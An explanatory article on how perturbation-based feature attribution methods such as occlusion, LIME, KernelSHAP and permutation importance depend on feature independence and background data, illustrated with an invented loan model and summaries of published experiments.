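# What perturbation-based explanations assume about data, and how realistic sampling relaxes it

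## How perturbation-based explanations work and what they need

A perturbation-based method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by altering the input and recording how the output changes. The model can be a neural network that labels photographs or a set of decision trees that scores loan applications, because the method only feeds it inputs and reads its outputs. The result is usually one number per feature, meant to express how far that feature pushed the output up or down. A feature is a component of the input, such as an applicant's income, a word in a sentence or a patch of an image. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, date from 2016 and 2017. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME's many variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025.

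All of these methods must deal with the fact that a trained model usually cannot run on part of an input. A loan model fitted to three features, for example, needs all three values. Some early methods trained a separate model for every subset of features, but the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, and the extra models are not the one being explained. Most methods therefore keep the original model and simulate removing a feature by replacing its value with another and running the model on the resulting input.

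Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found this principle in 26 existing methods and described each method by three choices: what replaces a removed feature, which quantity to measure (the prediction itself, its error against the true answer, or the error over a whole dataset), and how to summarise the results. The choice of summary also determines which subsets of features the method has to remove. This description shows that methods with separate histories are closely related. In the lecture slides *Removal-based explanations*, for example, Covert and Lee (2022) compare occlusion, designed for image networks, with the permutation test, designed for random forests. Both remove one feature at a time, but occlusion sets it to zero and measures the effect on one prediction, while the permutation test randomises it and measures the effect on the model's accuracy.

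The rest of this section uses an invented loan model whose inputs are income, years in employment and age. Every applicant starts with 20 points. The model adds 30 if income is at least 50,000 a year, 10 if the applicant has worked for at least ten years, and another 20 if both conditions hold. Age does not affect the score. The applicant in this example is 45, has worked for 20 years and earns 60,000 a year, which gives a score of 80.

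### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one feature with a fixed reference value, called the baseline, which is usually zero. It takes the resulting drop in output as that feature's importance. Setting income to zero lowers the applicant's score from 80 to 30, so income gets 50 points of credit. Setting employment to zero lowers it from 80 to 50, so employment gets 30. Age gets no credit because setting it to zero doesn't change the score.

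Occlusion takes only one model run per feature, plus the original prediction. But the credits add up to 80, while the scores of this applicant and an applicant with zeros everywhere differ by only 60. The 20-point bonus depends on income and employment together, so removing either one eliminates it, and occlusion counts it twice. Occlusion can also give too little credit. If either of two features were enough for a high score, removing one at a time would change nothing, and both would look irrelevant.

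### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) changes several features at once and fits a simple model, the local surrogate, to the outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of an input $x$ as

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

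Here $f$ is the model under study and $g$ is a candidate surrogate from a family $G$ of simple, normally linear models. The binary string $z'$ records which features a sample keeps, and $z$ is the full input built from that string. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ sums the squared differences between the surrogate's and the model's outputs. The weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ gives nearer samples more influence, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity; Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of features in the explanation. The $\arg\min$ selects the surrogate with the smallest sum of loss and penalty, and its coefficients are the explanation.

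The way a feature is removed depends on the type of data. In text the word disappears, and in an image the patch turns grey. For tables, according to Covert and colleagues' description of the standard software, LIME samples a replacement for each removed feature separately and avoids the applicant's actual value. It first divides numerical features into ranges, then samples from a range other than the applicant's.

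Suppose that every replacement income is below 50,000 and every replacement employment record is below ten years. Suppose also that all eight patterns of keeping and replacing features are equally common, that each replaced feature cuts a sample's weight to a third, and that the cap allows all three features. The fitted line then gives income 45, employment 25 and age 0, plus a constant of 8.75. The total, 78.75, is slightly below the real score of 80 because a straight line cannot represent the joint bonus. Equal weights would give income 40 and employment 20, while narrowing the neighbourhood further and further would move the figures towards occlusion's 50 and 30. The user can therefore shift the explanation by several points by changing the weighting, without changing the loan model.

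LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different explanations. Knab and colleagues list this instability among the method's main known problems. The running time depends mostly on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 samples, and about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network.

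### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows its summary from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players who contribute unequally. In the explanation setting the players are features, a coalition $S$ is the set of features kept at their observed values, and the value function $v(S)$ is the output credited to the model when it knows only those features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

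$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and the sum runs over every coalition $S$ that lacks $i$. $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$, and the exclamation mark denotes a factorial ($3!=3\cdot2\cdot1$). The bracket is what feature $i$ adds when it joins $S$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains the fraction as the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are in random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average contribution of $i$ over all orderings of the features.

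The rule is appealing because it is the only one that satisfies four conditions. The credits must add up to the difference in value between the full and the empty coalition; features that always contribute equally must get equal credit; a feature that never changes the value must get none; and a feature's credit in the sum of two games must equal the sum of its credits in each. These conditions don't determine $v$, so somebody still has to decide what the model outputs when only an applicant's income is given.

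*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces KernelSHAP, a general-purpose algorithm that takes replacement values from a background sample, a set of rows from the data. For example, the sample might contain four past applicants.

| Past applicant | Age | Years in employment | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 2 | 30,000 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 6 | 55,000 | 50 |
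| C | 50 | 25 | 40,000 | 30 |
| D | 58 | 30 | 70,000 | 80 |

The empty coalition has a value of 45, the average score. To value the coalition that contains only income, KernelSHAP sets income to 60,000 in all four rows, leaves the other columns unchanged and averages the new scores of 50, 50, 80 and 80, which gives 65. Employment alone has a value of 55, and the two together have a value of 80. Adding age to any coalition doesn't change its value. Income therefore adds 20 points when it is added before employment and 25 when it is added after, so its Shapley value is 22.5. Employment adds 10 or 15 points, so its Shapley value is 12.5. The Shapley values sum to 35, the difference between the applicant's score and the average.

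Three features make eight coalitions, but thirty make more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's way round this was to show that a regression of LIME's form returns the Shapley values exactly, provided that it drops the complexity penalty and weights each coalition by

$$\pi(z')=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features kept and $\binom{d}{|z'|}$ is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is largest for coalitions that keep very few features or nearly all of them. It is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the fitted line to match the model's average output at one end and the actual prediction at the other. KernelSHAP then queries a sample of coalitions instead of all of them and accepts some error in return. Each coalition costs one model run per background row.

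The three methods disagree about the same prediction of the same model:

| Feature | Occlusion | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 45 | 22.5 |
| Years in employment | 30 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Age | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each method's arithmetic is correct. The Shapley formula would give income 40 points if zeros replaced the missing values, so 10 of the 27.5 points between occlusion and KernelSHAP come from how the methods summarise the results and 17.5 from what they use as replacements. Half of the background applicants already earn enough to clear the threshold, so income gets less credit when this applicant's is compared with theirs than when it is compared with zero. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that when two methods make different choices like these, their disagreement reflects the choices, not the model.

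### Distributions and the data manifold

The joint distribution of the features describes how often each full combination of values occurs, such as how many applicants are 24, have worked for two years and earn 30,000. The marginal distribution of some of the features describes how often their values occur regardless of the others, such as the spread of ages among all applicants. The conditional distribution describes how often values occur among cases that share a value of another feature, such as the ages of people who have worked for 20 years. When features are independent, knowing one doesn't help predict the others, and the marginal and conditional distributions are the same.

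Each distribution yields its own value function. The marginal one, also called interventional or off-manifold, is $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$. It holds the kept features $x_S$ fixed, draws the absent ones $X_{\bar S}$ independently of them, and averages ($\mathbb{E}$) the outputs. KernelSHAP uses this function by default. The conditional one, also called observational or on-manifold, is $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$, the average output over cases that share the kept values. The two differ for the coalition that contains only age. Its marginal value is 45, the same as for the empty coalition. A crude conditional estimate would use only the two background applicants closest to age 45, C and D, whose scores average 55. Age would then receive credit even though the model ignores it, which some researchers consider a flaw and others consider the purpose of the conditional approach.

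Real data occupy only part of the space of possible inputs. This part is usually called the data manifold, and an off-manifold input is a combination of values that rarely or never occurs. KernelSHAP produces one when it keeps the applicant's 20 years in employment and takes the other values from row A, which gives a 24-year-old who started work at age four. The values taken from row A are consistent with each other because they come from the same row. LIME draws each column separately, so its replacement values can also be inconsistent with each other. Sarpong and Commey give the smallest possible case, in which two features are always equal in the data, so replacing only one of them with a different value always produces an off-manifold input.

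The invented loan model can handle a 24-year-old veteran because its rules are simple and don't use age. A model fitted to real data would have had no such people to learn from, so its output for them would be extrapolation. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, tested neural classifiers for tables and images on the inputs that explainers generate. The classifiers were badly calibrated on these inputs, meaning that a confidence of 80 per cent, for example, no longer matched how often the model was right. They also proved that, under the usual training loss for classifiers, this calibration error subtracts directly from the predictive power that an explainer assigns to a set of features. Their remedy rescales the model's confidence by a factor that depends on the share of features replaced. This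 corrects the probabilities on average, but the sample still contains unrealistic inputs such as the 24-year-old veteran.

*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier (2025)* goes further, arguing that an explanation built on synthetic inputs has no support in the distribution on which the classifier was trained. It concedes that LIME and Shapley sampling have a different aim, which is to understand the model over the entire input space. Testing the loan model on strange applicants makes sense for someone who wants to know how it would treat them.

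The three methods rest on four prerequisites, though not all to the same degree.

1. Features should be independent of one another. KernelSHAP needs this between kept and absent features if its results are to match SHAP's own definition, which uses the conditional distribution; tabular LIME draws every replaced feature as if it were independent of all the rest, while occlusion draws nothing and so makes no such assumption in its arithmetic.

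2. The explainer needs a sample of the data. KernelSHAP requires background rows and tabular LIME requires at least the frequencies and ranges of each feature, whereas occlusion with zeros, and LIME on text or images, can do without.

3. Absence must mean something. All three methods need this, and occlusion is the most exposed because it stakes everything on one baseline: an income of zero describes a person without earnings, which is different from an unknown income.

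4. The model must behave sensibly on composed inputs. All three methods need this as well, since each takes the model's outputs on those inputs at face value.

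## Where feature independence is assumed and what goes wrong

KernelSHAP, tabular LIME and permutation importance assume that features are independent, because they choose values for the absent features without regard to the values of the features that are kept. This does no harm if the features are independent, but Aas, Jullum and Løland point out in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (2019) that independent features are very rare in observational data. In the loan example, an applicant's age limits how many years they can have worked.

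### The four lines behind SHAP

Lundberg and Lee explicitly state the assumption of feature independence in a four-line derivation (equations 9 to 12). Here $h_x$ converts the binary string $z'$, which records the kept features $S$, into an input for the model $f$.

$$
\begin{aligned}
f(h_x(z')) &= \mathbb{E}[f(z)\mid z_S] && (9)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{z_{\bar S}\mid z_S}[f(z)] && (10)\\
&\approx \mathbb{E}_{z_{\bar S}}[f(z)] && (11)\\
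&\approx f\bigl([z_S,\ \mathbb{E}[z_{\bar S}]]\bigr) && (12)
\end{aligned}
$$

Line 9 defines SHAP values through the conditional value function. For the coalition containing only employment, that function equals the average score of everyone who has worked for exactly 20 years.

Line 10 is the same quantity in a different notation and assumes nothing new. Its subscript makes explicit that the kept features stay fixed while the absent ones follow their conditional distribution. Aas and colleagues write it as an integral,

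$$v(S)=\int f(x_{\bar S},x_S^{*})\;p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S=x_S^{*})\;dx_{\bar S},$$

where $x^{*}$ is the input to be explained and $p$ is a probability density. An exact calculation needs this density for every coalition, and for ordinary data nobody has it. A table with several numerical columns seldom contains even one other row with the same kept values, so there is usually nothing to average over.

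Line 11 avoids the problem by replacing $p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)$ with the marginal distribution $p(x_{\bar S})$. Any rows of the training data will do as a sample from it, and KernelSHAP averages over $K$ of them:

$$v_{\text{KernelSHAP}}(S)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_{\bar S}^{k},x_S^{*}).$$

According to Aas and colleagues, only this step of KernelSHAP needs independence. For the employment coalition, line 10 averages over people old enough to have worked for 20 years, while line 11 also gives those 20 years to the 24-year-old in row A. A larger background sample makes the estimate of line 11 more precise but brings it no closer to line 10. For this reason, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists KernelSHAP as a method that proposes one value function and computes another.

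Line 12 adds a shortcut for linear models. If the output is a weighted sum of the features, averaging the outputs gives the same result as running the model once on the average values, so each coalition needs one model run instead of $K$. The loan model has thresholds and is far from linear. Averaging the background applicants' features gives 15.75 years of work and an income of 48,750, which the model scores at 30, while the average of their scores is 45. Using line 12 for every coalition gives income 50 points and employment none, compared with 22.5 and 12.5 under line 11. The average applicant already clears the ten-year threshold, so the longer record of the applicant being explained appears to add nothing.

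Lundberg and Lee consider LIME's way of composing inputs equivalent to line 12. This fits their description of LIME for images, where the average of neighbouring pixels replaces a removed patch, but not LIME's tabular software, which draws random values.

A linear model makes line 12 exact, but it doesn't repair line 11. For a model $f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_jx_j$ with independent features, Aas and colleagues show that the Shapley values are $\phi_j=\beta_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[x_j])$. Line 11 gives this formula whether or not the features are independent, because it never uses the relationship between them. Line 10 does use it. For two normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, knowing $x_1$ shifts the expected value of the other feature to $\rho x_1$, and the conditional Shapley value becomes

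$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2).$$

KernelSHAP leaves out the last term, which grows in proportion to the correlation. Aas and colleagues measured the effect of such omissions using three normally distributed features, a fitted linear model and correlations from 0 to 0.98. They computed the true conditional Shapley values by numerical integration and compared several methods on 1,000 predictions. KernelSHAP did well when the features were independent, but every method that modelled the dependence beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The error comes entirely from the substitution in line 11, not from strange behaviour on unusual inputs, since a linear model applies the same formula everywhere.

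### The same step in LIME and permutation importance

Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, describe tabular LIME without the default division of numerical features into ranges. The algorithm draws new points from a normal distribution around the input $x_0$,

$$\check x_i\sim\mathcal N(x_0,\Sigma),\qquad \Sigma=\operatorname{diag}(s_1^2,\dots,s_m^2),$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of column $j$ in the training data and $m$ is the number of features. The matrix $\Sigma$ would normally also contain the covariances between columns. LIME sets all of them to zero, and for a normal distribution that amounts to independence.

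In the four background rows of the loan example, age and years of employment have a correlation of 0.998, with standard deviations of about 14 and 12 years. LIME still samples them independently around the applicant's age of 45 and 20 years of employment. It is therefore as likely to generate a 31-year-old with 32 years of employment as one with eight.

LIME weights each sample by its distance to the applicant, not to real data, so the weighting doesn't filter out the impossible person. Both 31-year-olds are one standard deviation from the applicant in age and one in employment. With the software's default neighbourhood width of $0.75\sqrt m$, both count about 55 per cent as much as the applicant's own row if their incomes match the applicant's.

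LIME's default neighbourhood is wide enough to include impossible cases, such as people who started work before they were born. Hooker and Mentch (2019) say in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that LIME avoids extrapolation because it examines the model close to the data, which would be true if the neighbourhood were very narrow.

Permutation importance is the permutation test mentioned earlier, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. It shuffles one column and records how much the model's error rises across a whole dataset:

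$$VI_j=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[L\bigl(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi,j})\bigr)-L\bigl(y_i,f(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The loss $L$ compares a prediction with the true answer $y_i$, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is row $i$ with a shuffled value in column $j$. Every value in the column still occurs as often as before, so shuffling preserves the marginal distribution and removes only the column's connection to the other columns. Hooker and Mentch note that when a model uses both sex and pregnancy, the shuffled data contain pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

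KernelSHAP produces composed inputs like these for a coalition that is missing only one feature. A coalition with only one feature gives a point on a partial dependence plot, a chart that shows the average prediction when one feature is set to the same value in every row. Evidence about how models behave under these older techniques therefore also applies to SHAP.

### Two features that are always equal

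The effect of line 11 is easiest to see in the case that Sarpong and Commey use to illustrate off-manifold inputs, in which two features always have the same value. Suppose that both are binary and that each value has probability 1/2. The model is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+c\cdot[x_1=1\text{ and }x_2=0],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The constant $c$ affects a single input, and that input never occurs.

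| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | Share of the data | Output for $c=0$ | Output for $c=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose KernelSHAP explains the input (1,1). With no features kept, it averages over whole rows of data and gets 0.5 for either value of $c$. If it keeps $x_1=1$ and draws the other feature from the data, half of the draws produce (1,1), where the output is 1, and half produce (1,0), where the output is $1+c$, so the average is $1+c/2$. If it keeps $x_2=1$ instead, the draws produce (1,1) and (0,1), and the outputs average 0.5. With both features kept, the value is 1.

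The conditional calculation never uses the last two rows of the table, because if either feature equals 1, so does the other. The output is then 1.

| Coalition | Marginal, $c=0$ | Marginal, $c=4$ | Conditional, either $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both features | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average of what it adds to the empty coalition and what it adds to the coalition $\{x_2\}$. For $c=0$, the marginal function gives $x_1$ a value of $\tfrac12[(1-0.5)+(1-0.5)]=0.5$ and $x_2$ a value of 0. For $c=4$, it gives $x_1$ a value of $\tfrac12[(3-0.5)+(1-0.5)]=1.5$ and $x_2$ a value of $\tfrac12[(0.5-0.5)+(1-3)]=-1$. The conditional function gives each feature 0.25 for both values of $c$.

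In general the marginal Shapley values are $(0.5+c/4,\ -c/4)$. They always add up to 0.5, the difference between the prediction and the average, but any split is possible, depending on $c$. With $c=-4$ the values are $(-0.5,\ 1)$, so the first feature, which counted in favour of the prediction, now counts against it. Neither training nor testing on real data provides any information about $c$, so the model's output for (1,0) depends on incidental choices such as the type of model or its random initialisation.

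Other methods that draw features independently have the same weakness. Kumar and colleagues explain that Quantitative Input Influence, an older Shapley method, draws every absent feature separately, so it creates impossible inputs even for the empty coalition. For $c=4$, the empty coalition has a value of 1.5 and the Shapley values are 1 and −1.5. If LIME weights all four inputs equally, it gives $(1,0)$ for $c=0$ and $(3,-2)$ for $c=4$.

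Models that are identical on the data can get different marginal explanations in settings far more general than two binary features. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows this by counting constraints. If $d$ hidden variables generate $n$ features with little noise, the data satisfy $n-d$ equations, such as $x_1-x_2=0$ in the example. Any formula for the model then belongs to a family with $n(n-d)$ dimensions whose members give the same outputs on the data. Marginal Shapley values differ between members, while conditional ones do not, because they use only the outputs that all members share. These differences can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature.

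Exact constraints are common because analysts often add columns calculated from others. Kumar and colleagues consider a table in which $X_3=X_1X_2$. If the explainer keeps the first two columns and draws the third independently, the third will almost certainly not equal their product. Weaker dependence makes some combinations rare instead of impossible, and the few real examples constrain the model's output there only loosely.

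The conditional answer gives $x_2$ half of the total even for $c=0$, when the model ignores $x_2$, just as it credits age in the loan model. Whether the marginal answer is right in that case is a separate dispute. For $c=4$, however, someone who has only seen the model work on real data would not expect the marginal answer of 1.5 and −1.

### Outliers with a known cause

To find out how often marginal explanations go wrong, a researcher needs predictions whose correct explanation is known. Frye and colleagues built such a case with 10,000 synthetic points, each with 20 numerical features. A hidden variable, either 0 or 1, generated each point. In normal points (99 per cent of the data), all 20 features were noisy readings of the hidden variable. In the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, so a correct explanation of an outlier should point to these five features.

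Frye and colleagues generated one such dataset for each of several noise levels, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.15. They trained an isolation forest, an outlier detector made of random decision trees, on each dataset, and every forest classified all the points correctly. They counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features received the five largest Shapley values. About a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at 0.15. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often at every noise level. For one outlier that they show in detail, the marginal method gave feature 7, which was normal, more credit than features 2, 4 and 5.

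The errors arise because the marginal calculation creates its own outliers. Half of the data has a hidden value of 0 and half has a hidden value of 1, so about half of the background rows conflict with the kept features. For example, the explainer might keep ten features close to 0 and take the other ten from a row in which every feature is close to 1. The resulting input is more irregular than any real outlier, in which only five features disagree with the rest.

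Frye and colleagues confirmed this by plotting the forest's outputs during the calculation for coalitions without the first five features. These coalitions should look normal. The outputs matched those for real data in the conditional calculation, but in the marginal calculation they followed a very different distribution and included many apparent outliers.

This is strong evidence about the mechanism, because the forest made no mistakes on the data and the cause of every outlier was certain. The error rates are less likely to hold for other data, because twenty noisy copies of the same hidden value are far more dependent than the columns of most tables. Frye and colleagues also sampled from the exact distributions that had generated the data, so their results for the conditional method don't include the estimation error it would have in practice.

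### Negative credit for a useful feature

Averaging Shapley values over many predictions doesn't remove the problem. Frye and colleagues define a feature's global Shapley value as its average credit, over a labelled dataset, for the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. They interpret this value as the part of the model's accuracy that comes from the feature, so a negative value would mean that the feature makes the model less accurate.

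They produced a negative value with two binary features and a binary outcome. They suggest reading the features as disease severity and treatment intensity, and the outcome as death. The following invented figures have the same structure.

| Illness | Treatment | Share of patients | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Light | 45% | 30% |
| Mild | Intensive | 5% | 20% |
| Severe | Light | 5% | 80% |
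| Severe | Intensive | 45% | 70% |

Intensive treatment lowers mortality for both mildly and severely ill patients, but doctors mostly give it to the severely ill. As a result, 65 per cent of intensively treated patients die, compared with 50 per cent of all patients. A model that only had data on treatment should therefore predict a higher risk for intensively treated patients. The marginal value function pairs intensive treatment with mild and severe illness equally often, which gives a mortality of 45 per cent. This is below the average for all patients, so the prediction moves in the wrong direction, and the global Shapley value of treatment is −0.015. The conditional value function uses the correct 65 per cent and gives a Shapley value of 0.023.

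In this example, the model's predicted risks equal the true ones. For such a model, a conditional global value can't be negative, because additional information never lowers the average probability assigned to the correct outcome. The negative marginal value therefore comes entirely from how the method mixes patients. It treats severe illness with light treatment as equally common as severe illness with intensive treatment, although the second group is nine times as large.

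Frye and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on abalone, a type of sea snail. They trained a neural network to predict whether an animal was older than the median age, and it was right in 78 per cent of test cases. Seven of the eight features are measurements of weight or length that rise together as the animal grows. The marginal method gave one feature a large negative global value. The conditional values, which the researchers had to estimate with additional models, were all positive. Nobody knows the true values, so the abalone result is weaker evidence than the synthetic one, but it shows that ordinary physical measurements are dependent enough to cause the problem.

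### Extrapolation under permutation

In the examples with two binary features, a formula or table fixed the output for every combination, but a fitted model has to extrapolate to combinations missing from its training data. Hooker and Mentch argue that this extrapolation explains why permutation importance exaggerates the importance of correlated features, a fault statisticians had reported repeatedly since at least 2007.

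They tested this on simulated data in which the correct ranking was known. The outcome was

$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small random error. Every feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In one version of the data all the features were independent; in the other, the first two had a correlation parameter of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch fitted random forests, neural networks and linear models to 2,000 rows and repeated the procedure 50 times.

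With independent features, all three types of model ranked the features correctly. When features were correlated, the linear models kept the correct order, but forests and networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. Correlation therefore distorts the ranking by coefficients only if the model is also flexible enough to behave differently away from the data.

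For a linear model with fitted coefficients $\hat\beta_j$, Hooker and Mentch proved that the expected importance of feature $j$ is $2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2$, where $\bar x_j$ is its average. The expected importance therefore depends only on the feature's fitted coefficient and its spread.

A smaller experiment used one of the flexible models, a random forest. The outcome depended on $x_1$ alone, but $x_2$ was strongly correlated with it, so all the data lay near a diagonal line. Near that line, the forest correctly responded only to $x_1$. Shuffling $x_2$ moves points into the two empty corners, where one feature is high and the other is low. The forest has no training data there, so some of its trees use outcomes from one end of the diagonal and some from the other. As a result, the prediction changes with $x_2$, and this irrelevant feature appears important.

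Neural networks failed in a different way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on this kind of data and found that the networks' predictions varied much more in the empty corners than near the diagonal. Any one network's predictions can therefore change a lot there, and the permutation method counts those changes as importance.

Hooker and Mentch acknowledge that extrapolation alone can't explain why the importance of both correlated features rose together in the larger simulation. They add that the forest also makes more of its splits on two features that share a signal.

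In a variant that gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ a coefficient of 0.8, the exaggeration disappeared in large samples when the correlation was weak. When the correlation was strong, the exaggeration shrank as the sample grew but was still present at 5,000 rows.

Hooker and Mentch also analysed hourly data from a bicycle-hire scheme, using 14 features to predict the number of rentals. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance but low when they shuffled its column and trained a new forest before measuring the loss of accuracy. Retraining avoids extrapolation because the new forest predicts on data like its training data. It also lets the forest use other features to recover information they share with temperature. The difference between the two rankings therefore reflects both extrapolation and a change in what the measure means, and the data don't show how much each contributes.

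The same ambiguity affects the simulation. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* with a different standard of correctness. They defined the correct importance as the value obtained by redrawing a feature conditionally on the others, with the true formula as the model. For $x_1$ and $x_2$, this value falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332 when the correlation parameter rises to 0.9, because each feature then contains little information that the other lacks. Ordinary permutation gave values close to 0.1667 for linear models and neural networks. These values are correct if importance should reflect the coefficients, as Hooker and Mentch assume, but about five times too high by the conditional standard. Random forests gave even larger values, which were wrong by either standard.

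Borgonovo and colleagues' networks did not show the exaggeration that Hooker and Mentch had found, although the data came from the same formula. The damage evidently depends on how a particular model was fitted, so it can't be predicted from the correlation between features alone.

The problem can be severe in models that perform well. Borgonovo and colleagues trained several models on the Boston Housing data, which has 506 entries and 13 features. One was a linear regression that included the products of pairs of features. It explained about 92 per cent of the variation in house prices in the test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots gave this feature an importance of about 220. The variance of the prices is 84.3, so with this feature shuffled, the model did worse than one that always predicts the average price. When Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the shuffling to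 plausible values, the importance fell to 0.72.

SHAP had the same problem with this regression. For a house with a market value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, both in thousands of dollars, SHAP assigned 448 to the property-tax rate. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, which was roughly −17, so the values for the other features had to total about −465. One of the predictions used in the calculation was a price of −1,000. Hooker and Mentch's result for linear models doesn't apply here, because the products of features make the regression non-linear and make its predictions far too high or low when two features take values that don't belong together.

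Extrapolation had much less effect on the random forest that Borgonovo and colleagues trained on the same data. The effect on the neural network was in between. Unrestricted shuffling inflated the importance of access to main roads to about four times its value under restricted shuffling, but the most important features stayed the same. A tree can only return averages of outcomes from its training data, so a forest will never predict a negative house price. This limits the size of its errors but also makes them harder to notice. In Hooker and Mentch's small experiment, the forest made only ordinary-looking predictions, yet an irrelevant feature still appeared important.

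## Why explainers need training data, and what happens without it

Even an explainer that treats features as independent needs some information from the data, if only to determine which replacement values are ordinary. Tabular LIME needs the least. It computes each column's mean and standard deviation, and uses the standard deviation to set the spread of its samples. As Stadler and colleagues explain, the two numbers also put the columns on a common scale, so the distance between two applicants doesn't depend on whether income is in pounds or thousands of pounds. The default version also needs each column's ranges and their frequencies. Without the ranges, LIME needs only sixty numbers for a table of thirty numerical columns, and the table's owner doesn't have to share any records.

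KernelSHAP needs actual rows of data. A learned sampler, which generates replacements that fit the kept values, needs the most data because it has to learn how the columns vary together.

### Every Shapley value is a comparison

The background rows also determine what the explanation compares the input with. Geada, Teofili and colleagues show this in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) with a model that adds four numbers. For the input (1, 2, 3, 4) and a background of zeros, the Shapley values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, as expected. When they instead drew 100 background rows uniformly between 0 and 10, the values became −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93.

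Both answers are correct. As the earlier formula for linear models implies, each contribution is the feature's value minus the background average, which is now about 5. The fourth feature has a value of 4, just below that average, so its contribution goes from the largest to the smallest in magnitude. (The exact contributions would be −4, −3, −2 and −1, but 100 random rows don't average exactly 5.) Zeros look like the natural choice here only because we know the formula, and we have no such guide for a model whose workings nobody understands.

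In the loan example, we can break the comparison down row by row, because KernelSHAP's values are the average of the values it would give with each row as the only background.

| Background | Average score | Income | Years in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| B only | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| C only | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| D only | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 45 | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| A, B and D | 50 | 13.3 | 16.7 |

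B earns enough but has worked for only six years, so employment accounts for the whole difference between B and the applicant. C has a long employment record but a low income, so income accounts for the whole difference between C and the applicant. If C is missing from the background, employment replaces income as the main factor. A lender who tells applicants the main factor would then give this applicant a different reason, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed.

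### Choosing the comparison on purpose

Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Explain Without Context*, argue that the background data should be chosen to suit the question. They trained a credit-scoring model on ten variables and explained its prediction for a customer who had defaulted. When the background was all applicants, or only those who had repaid, monthly income was the most important variable. When it was other defaulters, income mattered less than late payments and the use of revolving credit, and the contribution of revolving credit changed sign.

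The second model predicted the market value of footballers. One goalkeeper's reflexes rating of 82 raised his predicted value compared with all players, raised it less compared with other goalkeepers, and lowered it compared with the best goalkeepers. A goalkeeper who wants to know what to work on needs the last comparison.

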